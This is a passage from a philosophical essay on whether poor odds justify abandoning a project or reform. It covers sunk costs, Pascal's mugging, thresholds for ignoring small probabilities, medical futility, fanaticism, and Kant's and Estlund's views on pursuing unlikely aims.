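Sunk costs can also mislead people into stopping. Take the project that is certainly possible and has a 5% chance of success at each attempt. After fifty failures it has used up 100 units, as much as the prize is worth, so even success on the next attempt would leave an overall loss. The next attempt is still worth making, because it uses 2 units and returns 5 on average, but people may be tempted to stop because they feel they have already wasted enough.

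Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, surveyed independent inventors who had received highly diagnostic advice to stop work on their projects. Of these, 29% kept spending money and 51% kept spending time. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists, but inventors' overconfidence in their own judgement made no difference. Inventors who had spent more before the advice also spent more after it; those who had already spent $10,000, for example, spent another $10,000. This is what one would expect if inventors honour sunk costs, but it isn't conclusive, since those who had spent more may also have been richer or closer to finishing.

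Some economists think the textbook rule is too strict. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that it is often rational to take past spending into account because of the information it carries, its effect on one's reputation, or limits on money and time. For example, a builder who abandons projects halfway may find it hard to get customers, and a couple who have spent their savings on one house can't switch to another. These points don't conflict with the rule, because each concerns something that will happen after the decision. The information can also favour stopping, as in the worked example, where having spent 10 units means having failed five times.

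IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) presents another defence, by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie. People sometimes have no settled preference between two options, and once they have picked one, sticking with it gives them consistency and stability. That seems a fair reason to make a sixth attempt, which loses only 0.03 units on average, but it could hardly justify twenty attempts.

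The article's examples are less persuasive. John le Carré's first two novels sold modestly and his third was an international bestseller, and the Lisa, Apple's expensive failure of 1983, led to the Macintosh. Both examples were chosen after persistence had paid off, and the article would not have mentioned an editor who was just as patient with a writer who never sold. It does concede that the hard part is telling a project like the Lisa from one like Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding despite mounting evidence that it could never make a profit.

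### A bad approach or a hard problem

One of Yudkowsky's commenters complained about films in which the hero ignores everyone who tells him to quit and then succeeds. Another replied that the hero usually fails about three-quarters of the way through and then changes strategy. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said that the skill is to lose specific hopes under specific conditions, not to lose all hope. In the stopping example, giving up the approach means giving up the project because there is only one way to attempt it, but usually the two are different.

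*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone choosing between approaches to a problem. The solver has a fixed amount of effort to use at each moment and can pay for a new approach at any time. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and a flawed one never works. The problem is either easy or hard, and a valid approach takes longer, on average, to succeed on a hard problem. The solver sees only that success hasn't come yet, which could mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard.

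If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to work on each approach for a fixed amount of time, then switch to a new one and never go back. The solver should spend longer on each approach if new ones are harder to find, and less time if valid approaches tend to work quickly.

When the problem's difficulty is unknown, the best policy includes returning to earlier approaches. In one of Wu's numerical examples, a new approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a valid approach works twice as fast if the problem is easy. The solver spends 1.06 units of time on the first approach, then 1.06 on the second, then divides their effort between the two for 0.13 units before looking for a third. As more approaches fail, the solver should put more work into each one before looking for another.

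Failure on the second approach is evidence that the problem is hard. If so, the first approach's early failure is weaker evidence that the approach is invalid. With Wu's numbers, the chance that the first approach is valid rises from about 41% to 43% as the solver fails with the second.

The first approach is now more likely to be valid but also more likely to be slow, and Wu shows that the added risk of slowness always outweighs the added chance of validity. Its expected rate of success per unit of time therefore falls slightly, from 0.518 to 0.516, while the rate for an untried approach falls further, from about 1.05 to 0.98. The solver returns to the abandoned approach, even though its prospects are slightly worse than when they left it, because starting a new one has become less worthwhile.

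The reform's supporters might be in this position. Suppose they drop a petition after a few months and turn to lobbying, which also gets nowhere. They may conclude that the reform is harder to pass than they thought, and that the petition was a reasonable method but needed more time.

Wu's solver never gives up on the problem itself, as long as hard problems can still be solved. After enough failures, the solver becomes nearly certain that all the approaches tried so far were flawed. The solver learns nothing about the problem's difficulty from working on a flawed approach, so the estimate of that difficulty drifts back to where it started. Since a new approach was worth seeking at the start, it is worth seeking again. If hard problems are impossible, the solver stops looking for new approaches after a certain number of them.

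This supports persistence less than it seems to. In Wu's model, effort is free apart from the cost of new ideas, and the solver's only alternative to working on the problem is worth nothing. The solver therefore never has to decide whether to switch to a rival project, as someone who has one must. Wu also finds that when an investor takes a share of the rewards but an entrepreneur bears the whole cost of finding new ideas, the entrepreneur tries fewer approaches, and spends longer on each, than would be best for the two of them together.

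### What the defence concedes

People who defend quitting in this way accept the critics' main point, that poor odds alone are not a reason to stop. Their argument could even favor leaving a reform campaign with a 3% chance of success for a longer shot. For example, the same effort might raise the chance of a treaty worth 40,000 units from 0.1% to 0.3%, an expected gain of 80 units, which is more than the reform campaign offers.

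If another group then offered to do all the work on the treaty, and the campaigners had nothing else as good to do, they should go back to the reform, although its chance of passing would still be 2%. Even in the stopping example, where the person quits because a probability has fallen, the failures matter because they lower the expected benefit of the next attempt.

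## The case for ignoring very small chances

Some philosophers think that when the chance of success is below some threshold, a rational person may treat it as zero, however valuable success would be. Decision theorists call this discounting small probabilities. On this view, it is sound to conclude that an attempt is pointless because its odds are below the threshold, even when there is nothing better to do with the effort.

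### The mugger and the coin game

The view owes much of its appeal to a story called Pascal's mugging, which *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) retells from a 2009 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A stranger asks you for a small sum of money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. He is almost certainly lying. But if you think there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he isn't, his offer is worth 1,000 happy days on average, and by the expected-value rule you should pay. If you trust him less than that, he can promise more. Yudkowsky discussed versions of the problem in 2007, the same year he compared "small is better than zero" to buying lottery tickets.

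You could keep the rule and still refuse to pay. Rethink Priorities' post *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that bigger promises should be harder to believe. If an offer ten times as large is only a tenth as credible, the stranger gains nothing by raising it. But you would need a reason to think your doubts grow as fast as his offers.

The idea of ignoring tiny chances is much older than the mugger. The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a 1714 letter about a puzzle he had invented. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible flip adds $1 to the game's expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4, and so on), so the expected value is infinite. Yet hardly anybody would pay much to play what philosophers now call the St. Petersburg game. Bernoulli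 answered that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls".

### Where to put the threshold, and why

The French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance below 1 in 10,000, which was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day. He thought reasonable people ignore that danger. With his threshold, the St. Petersburg game is worth about $13, because the chance that the first heads comes on any given flip after the thirteenth is below 1 in 10,000. The mathematician Condorcet preferred a threshold of 1 in 144,768. That was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's, and he thought nobody would worry about that difference.

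Buffon's reason has two weaknesses. A man who doesn't worry about dying today usually has no easy way to reduce the risk, so perhaps he ignores it because *d* is small, not because *p* is. If a free pill removed the risk, he would presumably take it. The risk also accumulates, and at 1 in 10,000 a day he has about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, which is enough to make life insurance sensible.

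Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), argues that people who always maximize expected utility can have a high probability of ending up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason. He ignores chances below about 1 in 2 quadrillion, a far lower threshold than Buffon's. He reached this figure by working backwards from the $50 he would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, which implies that he counts the first fifty flips and ignores the rest. He doesn't think everyone has to use the same figure.

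Monton's main reason for ignoring very small chances is that people live only once. Rethink Priorities gives an example with larger chances, a gamble with a 0.1% chance of winning 1 million and a 99.9% chance of losing 10. Its expected value is 990.01, slightly more than a sure 990. Someone who could choose millions of times should gamble every time, but someone who chooses once will almost certainly end up 1,000 worse off by gambling. This is a reason to care about what will probably happen, but it doesn't require ignoring chances below some threshold, since a person who is merely averse to risk would also take the 990.

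Nicholas Smith, another defender, argues that people may ignore tiny chances but don't have to. Any standard for a practical activity, he says, has to tolerate small errors. A builder whose plan calls for a board 10.5 cm wide can use one that is 2 mm wider or narrower, because the building will be just as good. Smith thinks the same is true of decisions, so people can ignore sufficiently small chances and still decide perfectly rationally. But the builder can explain why 2 mm makes no difference, perhaps because the brackets fit either way. With the mugger's offer, the tiny chance changes which choice the rule favours, so somebody who ignores it still has to show that they have lost nothing important.

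Rethink Priorities tries to supply the missing reason by distinguishing known odds from guesses. You know the odds on a fair roulette wheel. You have no such model for the mugger's offer, so "one in a quadrillion" is only a rough expression of disbelief. Your evidence is like a ruler marked only in centimetres, which is too coarse to show whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 cm wide. Rethink Priorities argues that if your evidence can't distinguish a chance of one in a billion from no chance, you may treat them as equal when you decide. On this account, the threshold depends on the quality of the evidence, so it isn't arbitrary. Monton makes a related point, that nobody can assign careful probabilities to the countless remote possibilities, such as a second mugger around the corner who offers twice as much.

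This explains why you might distrust the figure, but not why you should replace it with zero. If your evidence is consistent with anything from zero to 1 in 900 million, zero is only the lowest number in the range. The post's best answer is that counting such figures would favor the most speculative projects, since a vaguer estimate is more likely to include an enormous payoff.

### A threshold in medicine

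Doctors have proposed a similar rule with a much higher threshold. In 1990 the physician Lawrence Schneiderman, with Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen, suggested calling a treatment futile if it had failed in the last 100 cases. Schneiderman later defended this as common sense, since doctors can never be absolutely certain that a treatment will fail and so must decide how many failures are enough. The three also argued that doctors ordinarily have no duty to offer futile treatment.

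A hundred failures in a row don't show that a treatment never works. If none of *n* patients responds, the true response rate could plausibly be anything from zero to about 3 in *n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the "rule of three", and *Phase 2 trial of palbociclib and ganitumab*, a report on drugs for a bone cancer, applies it to its own patients. For 100 patients, the upper limit is about 3%. A treatment that works for 3% of patients would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time, and one that works for 1% would do so about 37% of the time.

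Schneiderman knew that statisticians could calculate such a limit and still thought the rule reasonable. But the rule can cover a treatment that is as likely to succeed as the reform. If the patient will otherwise die, the treatment raises the chance of survival by up to three percentage points, which is a bigger difference than the reform campaign makes.

In practice, doctors apply the word "futile" to much better odds. *Use of the Medical Futility Rationale in Do-Not-Attempt-Resuscitation Orders* looked at patients for whom doctors in training had ruled out resuscitation because it was too unlikely to work. The doctors estimated the chance of surviving to leave hospital at 0% for 60% of these patients, but at 5% or more for 32% and at 75% for one. Nonwhite patients had 2.7 times the odds of receiving this judgement, after adjustment for organ failure and the doctors' survival estimates.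 This suggests that something besides the chance of survival affected the judgement.

*Can physicians' judgments of futility be accepted by patients?* reports a Japanese survey that asked people directly for the threshold for futility. Of the 401 doctors, 41% would not name one. Among those who did, answers ranged from 0% to 80%, with a median of 10%. The public's median was also 10%, though their answers ran up to 95%. Someone who calls a treatment with a 10% chance futile probably means that the chance isn't worth what the patient would go through, since 10% is hardly as good as nothing. That judgment compares *d* × *V* with *c*, though the word "futile" hides the comparison.

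### Level or difference made

A threshold for ignoring small chances could apply to the probability of an outcome or to the difference an action makes to that probability. Buffon's figure is a probability, and Condorcet's is a difference between two probabilities. The choice matters a great deal for campaigns. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and consider four reforms, each worth 5,000 units, with a campaign that would use 20 units.

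| Chance without and with the campaign | Gain by expected value | Gain if levels below 1% count as zero | Gain if differences below one point count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9% to 1.1% | 10 | 55 | 0 |
| 0.1% to 0.9% | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% to 50.8% | 40 | 40 | 0 |

If the threshold applies to the level, it doesn't affect the main reform, because 2% and 3% are both above it. But this reading misjudges the second reform. The campaign raises the chance by only 0.2 percentage points, from 0.9% to 1.1%, and isn't worth 20 units. Because 0.9% counts as zero and 1.1% counts in full, the campaign appears to create the whole 1.1% and gain 55 units. The third campaign appears to achieve nothing, although it makes a difference four times as large.

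Applying the threshold to the difference avoids that jump, but it also means dismissing the fourth campaign, for a reform with even odds. On this reading, the verdict doesn't depend on poor odds. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that people who dislike chasing tiny chances still need this reading. In real cases such as voting, the preferred candidate usually has a middling chance, and one person's effort changes it very slightly. Someone who finds it absurd to give up a sure good for a one-in-a-billion chance should find it equally absurd to give it up to raise a chance from 50% to 50.0000001%.

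Tarsney then shows that ignoring all small differences in probability leads to circular preferences. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, one of which will be drawn, and every ticket pays you 101 units. Somebody offers to add 1 unit to every ticket's prize if you let them take 101 off the prize on ticket 1. You would then get 1 unit if ticket 1 came up and 102 otherwise. If you ignore differences of one percentage point, the loss doesn't count and the extra unit does, so you accept. You then accept the same deal for each of the other tickets in turn. At the end, every ticket has gained 100 and lost 101, so you have exchanged a sure 101 for a sure 100, even though each step looked like an improvement.

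The circle gets longer as the threshold gets lower. For someone who ignores only differences below one in a quadrillion, the circle has at least a quadrillion steps, so nobody could lead them through it in practice. Tarsney still thinks these circles are a serious drawback to avoiding long shots.

### Many chances, each too small to count

Suppose there are 100 unrelated reforms, each worth 5,000 units. None can pass without a campaign, and a campaign that uses 20 units would give a reform a 0.5% chance. Each campaign is worth 25 units on average, slightly more than it uses. A rule that ignores chances below 1% would treat all 100 campaigns as worthless, whether it is applied to the chance of success or to the increase in that chance. But if people ran all of them, there would be a 39% chance that at least one reform passed. A cautious person might still decline because of the 61% chance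 of losing all 2,000 units, but they could do so without ignoring the 39% chance of success.

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that when people consider the whole series of decisions they will face, all but the most risk-averse would want to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. If the series should guide each choice, this favours running the campaigns. The argument is much more persuasive for chances of 0.5% than for the mugger's offer, because nobody will meet enough muggers to expect one of them to be honest.

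Kosonen describes how ignoring small chances can go wrong when many people do it. In one of her cases, an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of stopping it. If enough operators fire, one of them will probably succeed. If each treats their own chance as zero and doesn't fire, to save the small cost, the asteroid will almost certainly hit. In another case, somebody at a celebration shoots into the air above a crowd. Each bystander enjoys the excitement and faces a negligible risk, so the shot looks good for each of them, but the bullet will probably hit somebody.

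A defender of thresholds can reply that each operator should ask what all the operators could achieve together. That would save the Earth, but Kosonen objects that whether you should fire would then depend on whether other people have missiles, even if they are far away and you can't affect what they do. An operator with the same tiny chance of success should do nothing if theirs is the only defence system, but fire if there are a million.

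Rethink Priorities admits that a case like this casts the most doubt on its view. It replies that if your evidence allows a range of chances, you may choose which one to act on, and you should choose a higher one when underestimating would be catastrophic and overestimating would only waste a missile. That seems right, but it lets the stakes decide whether a tiny chance counts, and the threshold was meant to exclude such chances whatever the stakes.

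### Repairs to the rule

Kosonen discusses several other problems, some of which defenders can fix. One is how finely to divide up the outcomes. The reform has a 2% chance of passing, which clears a 1% threshold. But if passing in spring, summer, autumn and winter count as separate outcomes, each with a 0.5% chance, all four fall below the threshold. Defenders can group equally good outcomes together, but that isn't enough if passing in spring is slightly better than passing in summer.

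Tail discounting is a better repair. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) develops it without endorsing it. You rank the possible results from worst to best and ignore the extremes at both ends. In one version, with a threshold of 1%, you cut off the best 1% and the worst 1% and rescale the rest. It then doesn't matter how you divide up the year, because the results are ranked by value and the cut removes one percentage point of success either way. The 2% chance of reform counts as about 1%, and the 3% chance as about 2%, so the campaign still gains about 50 units. This version also removes the jump, since going from 0.9% to 1.1% now counts for about 5 units instead of 55.

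Another problem is that ignoring a chance means ignoring everything that depends on it. A free lottery ticket is better than no ticket, but if its chance of winning counts as zero, the two are equally good. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude an unlikely disaster from their reasoning will be indifferent between a small risk of it and a much smaller one. The usual fix is to use the ignored chances as tie-breakers. You then take the free ticket, but you still wouldn't pay a penny for it, however large the prize.

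Kosonen thinks the hardest problem is that people who ignore small chances can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Suppose the threshold is 1% and you hold a ticket that gives you a 1.8% chance of 5,000 units, but only if a coin lands heads.

1. Before the toss, your ticket gives you a 0.9% chance of the prize, which counts as nothing. A dealer offers to exchange it for a ticket that pays a sure 20 units on heads, for a fee of 1. You accept, because a half chance of 20 is worth 10.
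2. The coin lands heads, so you have 20 units coming. The dealer now offers you the 1.8% chance of 5,000 instead, for another fee of 1. That chance is above the threshold and worth 90, so you accept.

You now have what your first ticket would have given you, but you are 2 units poorer. If the coin had landed tails, you would have lost 1 unit. Tail discounting doesn't prevent these losses. The 0.9% chance lies entirely within the best 1% and still counts as nothing, while the 1.8% chance counts as about 0.8%, which makes it worth about 41 units, more than the sure 20. You could avoid the loss by making a plan before the toss and sticking to it, a response Kosonen examines among others. But you would then have to refuse the second offer even though it had become a good one by your own standards.

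### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas show what would happen if we avoided the threshold's problems by dropping it and following the expected-value rule everywhere. On your deathbed, you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving you 10 years. That seems an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 99.9% of 99.9%, or about 99.8%. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by a thousandth of its previous value. If every trade is an improvement and you take them all, after 50,000 trades you have less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of an unimaginably long life, and you die shortly afterwards.

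There are only three ways to respond. You can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which means that for any sure good, some tiny chance of a large enough good is better. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and other writers call it fanaticism. You can say that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a slightly lower chance, which they call timidity. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, so a series of improvements can leave you no better off.

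Discounting small probabilities is a form of timidity. With a 1% threshold, you would accept the first 4,602 trades, which keep your chance of living above 1%. You would refuse the next, which multiplies the years by ten but lowers the chance from 1.0009% to 0.9999%. By then you have already given up a guaranteed year of life for a 99% chance of dying at once, so the threshold doesn't prevent a bad outcome. Kosonen notes that no threshold seems to rule out all the objectionable gambles and only those. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that a vague threshold might soften the problem, since it is also vague which gambles are objectionable.

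Another way to be timid is to set a limit on how valuable anything can be. Extra years would then add less and less value, and the devil's later offers would be worth almost nothing. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that this also distorts choices with ordinary odds. Suppose 10 billion happy years would take you almost to the limit, and you must choose between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives you 10 billion happy years on heads and one hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10<sup>80</sup> happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. You would have to prefer the first, giving up a 50% chance of almost 10<sup>80</sup> extra happy years to avoid a 50% chance of one extra hour of misery.

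### Defending fanaticism

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defends fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. In his main example, you can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria, or to speculative physics research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. By expected value the research is better, even if the chance is one in 10<sup>100</sup>. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive too, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small chances. In one study he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

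One of his main arguments, which Beckstead and Thomas also use, is that people who reject fanaticism must let remote events affect their choices. Suppose you ignore any chance below 1%, and you can choose between two projects. The first has a 0.999% chance of helping a trillion people. The second has a 0.002% chance of helping 1,000. The first is obviously better. Now suppose that 1,000 other people, in a distant galaxy you can't affect, will receive help in exactly the circumstances where the first project would succeed. Counting everybody, the first project now offers a 0.999% chance that a trillion and one thousand people get help, which is below 1%. The second offers a 1.001% chance that 1,000 do, which is above 1%. You would have to choose the second project because of those distant people.

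Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the principle behind this argument can't be right in general. The principle is that if one option is better than another, it stays better when you add the same distant lives to both. In one version of the St. Petersburg game, W, the prize is 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives. Options X and Y each have the same odds as W but always give one life fewer: a half chance of 1 life, a quarter chance of 3, and so on. W is clearly better than either X or Y. The principle therefore implies that two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, are better than X here and Y there.

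But Russell can arrange X and Y so that together they always equal two copies of W, which means two copies of W can't be better than X and Y together. If an extra coin lands heads, X gives 1 life and Y gives twice W's result minus 1. If it lands tails, they swap. Each still has the right odds, because it gives 1 life half the time and 3, 7, 15 or more lives the other half.

Russell concludes that nobody can use the principle without restriction. He finds a similar fault in Wilkinson's argument that people should choose now as they know they would choose if they learned more. Narrower versions of both principles still support fanaticism with stronger assumptions. He doesn't know whether fanaticism is true and thinks every consistent view is very strange.

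Kosonen argues against fanaticism with a story in which following the expected-value rule almost certainly goes badly, even in the long run. Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. If it lands heads, he will create an astronomical number of happy planets, and if it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer terribly for fifty years. He will repeat the offer every fifty years, 20 million times in all, but the chance that the coin ever lands heads is one in a googolplex, a number with more zeros than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pascal accepts every time because the expected value is enormous. The usual long-run defence of the rule is that a series of gambles will pay off even if most of them fail, but this whole series will almost certainly fail.

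Tarsney favours the view that rationality requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite. A person may have no settled preference between a sure good and a tiny chance of a vast one. In the lottery with 100 tickets, they can take the small sure gains for as long as they like, provided that they treat each choice as a commitment and refuse the last deal, which would leave them with less than they started with. This lets someone turn the mugger away without a theory of exactly when chances stop counting. Tarsney admits that his only reason to prefer this view to fanaticism is that fanaticism is so hard to believe.

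### How far this is from an ordinary long shot

Most of this dispute concerns chances far smaller than those of an ordinary long shot.

| Threshold | How many times larger a 1% chance is | How many times larger a 0.1% chance is |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | about 1,450 | about 145 |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 20 trillion | 2 trillion |

The reform's 2% chance of success and the one percentage point that the campaign would add are both above all three thresholds. The weaker campaign's 0.1-point gain is too, and that campaign is a mistake only because it gains too little for its cost. One volunteer's share of the gain, however, could fall below some of the thresholds. If 10,000 people contributed equally to the one-point gain, each would add one in a million, which is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but far above Monton's.

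Philosophers worry most about even smaller chances. Russell quotes an argument by Bostrom that cutting one part in 10<sup>24</sup> from the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects would be better than saving 100,000 lives directly. A person can reject this argument and still campaign for the reform.

Someone could set a higher threshold to cover the reform, as the doctors' rules effectively do. But a threshold that treats a 2% chance as zero would also let Buffon's 56-year-old ignore his roughly 1.8% chance of dying in the next six months.

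## The case that a right aim does not depend on the odds

Everyone in the dispute over thresholds weighs the chance of success, though some round it off first. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant defended working for an uncertain improvement without weighing its chance. He thought that a person with a duty to pursue an aim must keep pursuing it unless somebody proves it impossible.

### Kant's reply to Mendelssohn

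Kant made this argument in 1793, in the third part of an essay usually known as *Theory and Practice*, where he was answering his late friend Moses Mendelssohn. In 1780 the dramatist Gotthold Ephraim Lessing had described history as the education of the human race, with providence as the teacher. Mendelssohn replied to Lessing, by then also a late friend, in *Jerusalem* (1783). He wrote that individuals improve but humanity as a whole only moves back and forth between fixed limits, and he told his readers to look at what actually happens. Merritt, in *Mendelssohn and Kant on Human Progress*, thinks Mendelssohn had other good reasons for his view. Lessing's picture supported the claim that Christianity was an advance on Judaism. Moral progress also seems to consist in people's choices and attitudes, so it is hard to see how a species could make it.

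Kant's argument has five steps.

1. Each generation has a duty to influence later ones so that they become better.
2. Nobody has a duty to achieve the impossible.
3. So anyone with this duty must assume that improvement is possible.
4. History gives grounds for doubting this, but it doesn't prove that improvement is impossible.
5. A mere doubt can't cancel a duty, so the duty stands, however uncertain the improvement.

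Kant said that he didn't have to prove that humanity would progress, and that his opponents had to prove that it wouldn't. He called the duty to work for improvement *liquidum*, a lawyer's word for a debt that is established and payable. The rule against attempting the impracticable is sound, but it releases people from that duty only if improvement really is impracticable, and nobody has shown that. So Kant called the rule *illiquidum*, an unsettled claim. In the same way, somebody who certainly owes 100 coins can't refuse to pay because the lender might turn out to owe him something too.

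Kant also wrote that a lack of past success doesn't justify abandoning even a technical project. His example was balloon flight, which had first carried people only ten years earlier. He thought past failure was even less of a reason to abandon a moral aim. He could accept that repeated failures lower the chance of success, as they do for somebody deciding whether to make a sixth attempt, but he denied that a lower chance releases anyone from a duty.

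If people have a duty to work for the reform, then on Kant's view neither a 2% chance of success nor a 0.002% chance would cancel it. In *Kant on Non-Linear Progress*, Møller (2021) reads him as holding that the duty to promote progress requires the ideal to be possible, but that the possibility can be very slim.

Step 2 creates a difficulty, because if nobody has a duty to achieve the impossible, somebody who is 90% sure that improvement is impossible should apparently be at least 90% sure that they have no duty to achieve it. Kant could reply that he was surer of the duty than of any lesson from history, but this will persuade only people who share his confidence. The difficulty doesn't affect the reform, since anyone who gives it a 2% chance already accepts that it could pass. But few people could be as sure of a duty to support one particular reform as Kant was of people's duty to leave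 their descendants a better world.

Besides arguing from duty, Kant gave reasons to expect progress. He thought that his own age had made considerable moral progress, and that people complained of decline because their standards had risen. He also expected war to become so expensive that states would eventually accept common laws, even against their will. This "immeasurably distant success", he wrote, would depend less on what people did than on what nature or providence did with them. Under the expected-value rule, this comes close to conceding that *d*, the difference anybody's effort makes, is small. Kant could concede this because he did not base the duty on the size of the effect.

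### Standards that people will never meet

In *Utopophobia*, the American philosopher David Estlund (2014) defends the more limited claim that a theory of justice is not defective just because people will never live up to it. Political philosophers often dismiss theories for this reason, but Estlund replies that such a theory does not predict that people will live up to it. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a standard is false if people are unable to meet it, but being unlikely to do something is different from being unable to do it. The chance that Estlund will dance like a chicken during a lecture is almost zero, yet he could easily do it.

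A harder case is the person who can't bring himself to do what he should. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, a summary of his book, Estlund (2020) gives the example of Bill, who dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to take it to the kerb. Selfishness doesn't excuse Bill, and it wouldn't excuse anyone even if the whole human race were as selfish as he is. Estlund concludes that a theory of justice can require people to be less selfish than human nature makes them.

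Suppose the reform has a 2% chance because most legislators would rather not vote for it. Any of them could vote for it, so their reluctance is no evidence that the reform is unjust or worth less than 5,000 units. Disappointed supporters can easily move from "it will never pass" to "it wasn't such a good idea", and Estlund's argument gives them a good reason not to. But if the legislators have studied the reform and expect it to do harm, its poor prospects are some evidence that it is worth less than its supporters think.

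Estlund's conclusion is much weaker than Kant's. He agrees that people should consider the likelihood of success when choosing practical goals, and he warns that pursuing something unattainable can be wasteful or even disastrous. For example, the best institutions for very impartial people might not let victims of injustice claim compensation, because such claims could encourage selfish thinking, but abolishing compensation among people as they are might be a disaster. He therefore wants two kinds of theory, one about what justice requires and one about what to do given that people won't meet those requirements. Someone who agreed with him could think a society unjust for lacking a reform and still think it a mistake to campaign for it.

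He also separates doing something from getting others to do it. A school requires a teenage boy to arrive on time. He could, but he preens in front of the mirror every morning and his parents can't hurry him. The requirement applies to the boy, so his parents' helplessness doesn't make it unreasonable. The reform's campaigners are in the parents' position. The legislators could pass the reform tomorrow, but the campaigners can raise its chance of passing only to 3%.

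### Feasibility as a matter of degree

Other philosophers have tried to say how far a poor chance of success should count against a political proposal. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith propose two tests in *Political Feasibility*, quoted in Stemplowska's *Feasibility* (2016). Under the first, a proposal is infeasible if it conflicts with a hard constraint, one that nobody could overcome, such as a law of logic or nature. The second test ranks the proposals that pass the first by how likely they are to succeed if the people concerned try, given soft constraints, which are obstacles that people can change.

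Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, turns the comparison into a formula. An outcome is as feasible as it is probable given the best action available to the agent, who may be a person or an organised group. The main soft constraints are economic, institutional and cultural. An agent's own reluctance doesn't reduce feasibility, because Lawford-Smith doesn't want it to excuse them morally, but other people's reluctance does. So it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, since Kim would have to let them out first.

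By this measure, the reform is highly feasible for the legislature, which only has to vote for it. If the campaign is the best thing the campaigners can do, the reform's feasibility for them is 3%. That is their chance of success if they try, which is different from how much trying raises the chance. One option can have a higher chance of success than another and yet make less difference.

| | Chance without the campaign | Feasibility for the campaigners | Difference made | Gain minus the cost of 20 |
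|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 30 |
| Weak campaign | 2% | 2.1% | 0.1 points | −15 |
| Popular reform | 60% | 60.1% | 0.1 points | −15 |

The popular reform is about twenty times as feasible as the one in the main case, but only the main campaign is worth running. Somebody who chose projects by feasibility alone would make a version of the fatalistic inference, even though feasibility is measured on the assumption that people try. Feasibility also doesn't reflect how much effort a project takes. In Lawford-Smith's example, a man could spend all his time and resources staging his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage. The effort doesn't make the plan less feasible, though it may be a reason not to carry it out.

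Lawford-Smith recommends weighing feasibility against the value of the outcome and the risks of pursuing it. An outcome with low feasibility can be worth pursuing if it would be very good. Lawford-Smith and Kant agree that only zero feasibility rules a project out.

### Is "not impossible" enough?

Critics object that almost any project can pass such a weak test. Lawford-Smith (2011) observes that if "feasible" means only conceptually or metaphysically possible, almost everything political philosophers propose will qualify, including the plans of anarchists and communists. Stemplowska imagines that you have a heart attack in her house. She is no surgeon, but with extraordinary luck she could repair your heart by operating. She denies that this makes the operation feasible. For simplicity she assumes that a feasible action must have at least a 50% chance of success if tried, though she is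 open to a higher or lower figure.

A 50% threshold would rule out the reform campaign, which is worth running. The heart attack example doesn't show that we need a threshold, because there are better reasons not to operate. An amateur operation would almost certainly kill you, and calling an ambulance would give you a far better chance. If you were certain to die without the operation, and it gave you a 3% chance of survival, trying it would be much less absurd.

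Kant's defenders can also reply that he never treated possibility as a reason to act. The duty comes first, and it would lapse if its aim were impossible. A plan to reach the Moon by ladder doesn't become a duty just because it breaks no law of logic. This answers the complaint that the test licenses any project, but two problems remain. People who wrongly believe they have a duty to pursue a cause will see no reason to stop when the evidence turns against them. Kant's test is also no help in choosing between good causes. The reform, the treaty and the vaccination drive are all worthwhile and possible, but a group with only 20 units of effort can't give each of them 20.

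A duty to pursue an aim also does not settle how much effort the aim deserves. The main campaign and the weak one would both serve the reform, so Kant's argument supports them equally, though one achieves ten times as much as the other. Møller admits that Kant's advice to act as if progress were real "gives very little specific guidance". *Duty, nature, right* (2007) finds that Kant insists on the duty but gives no conclusive answer about how individuals might act on it.

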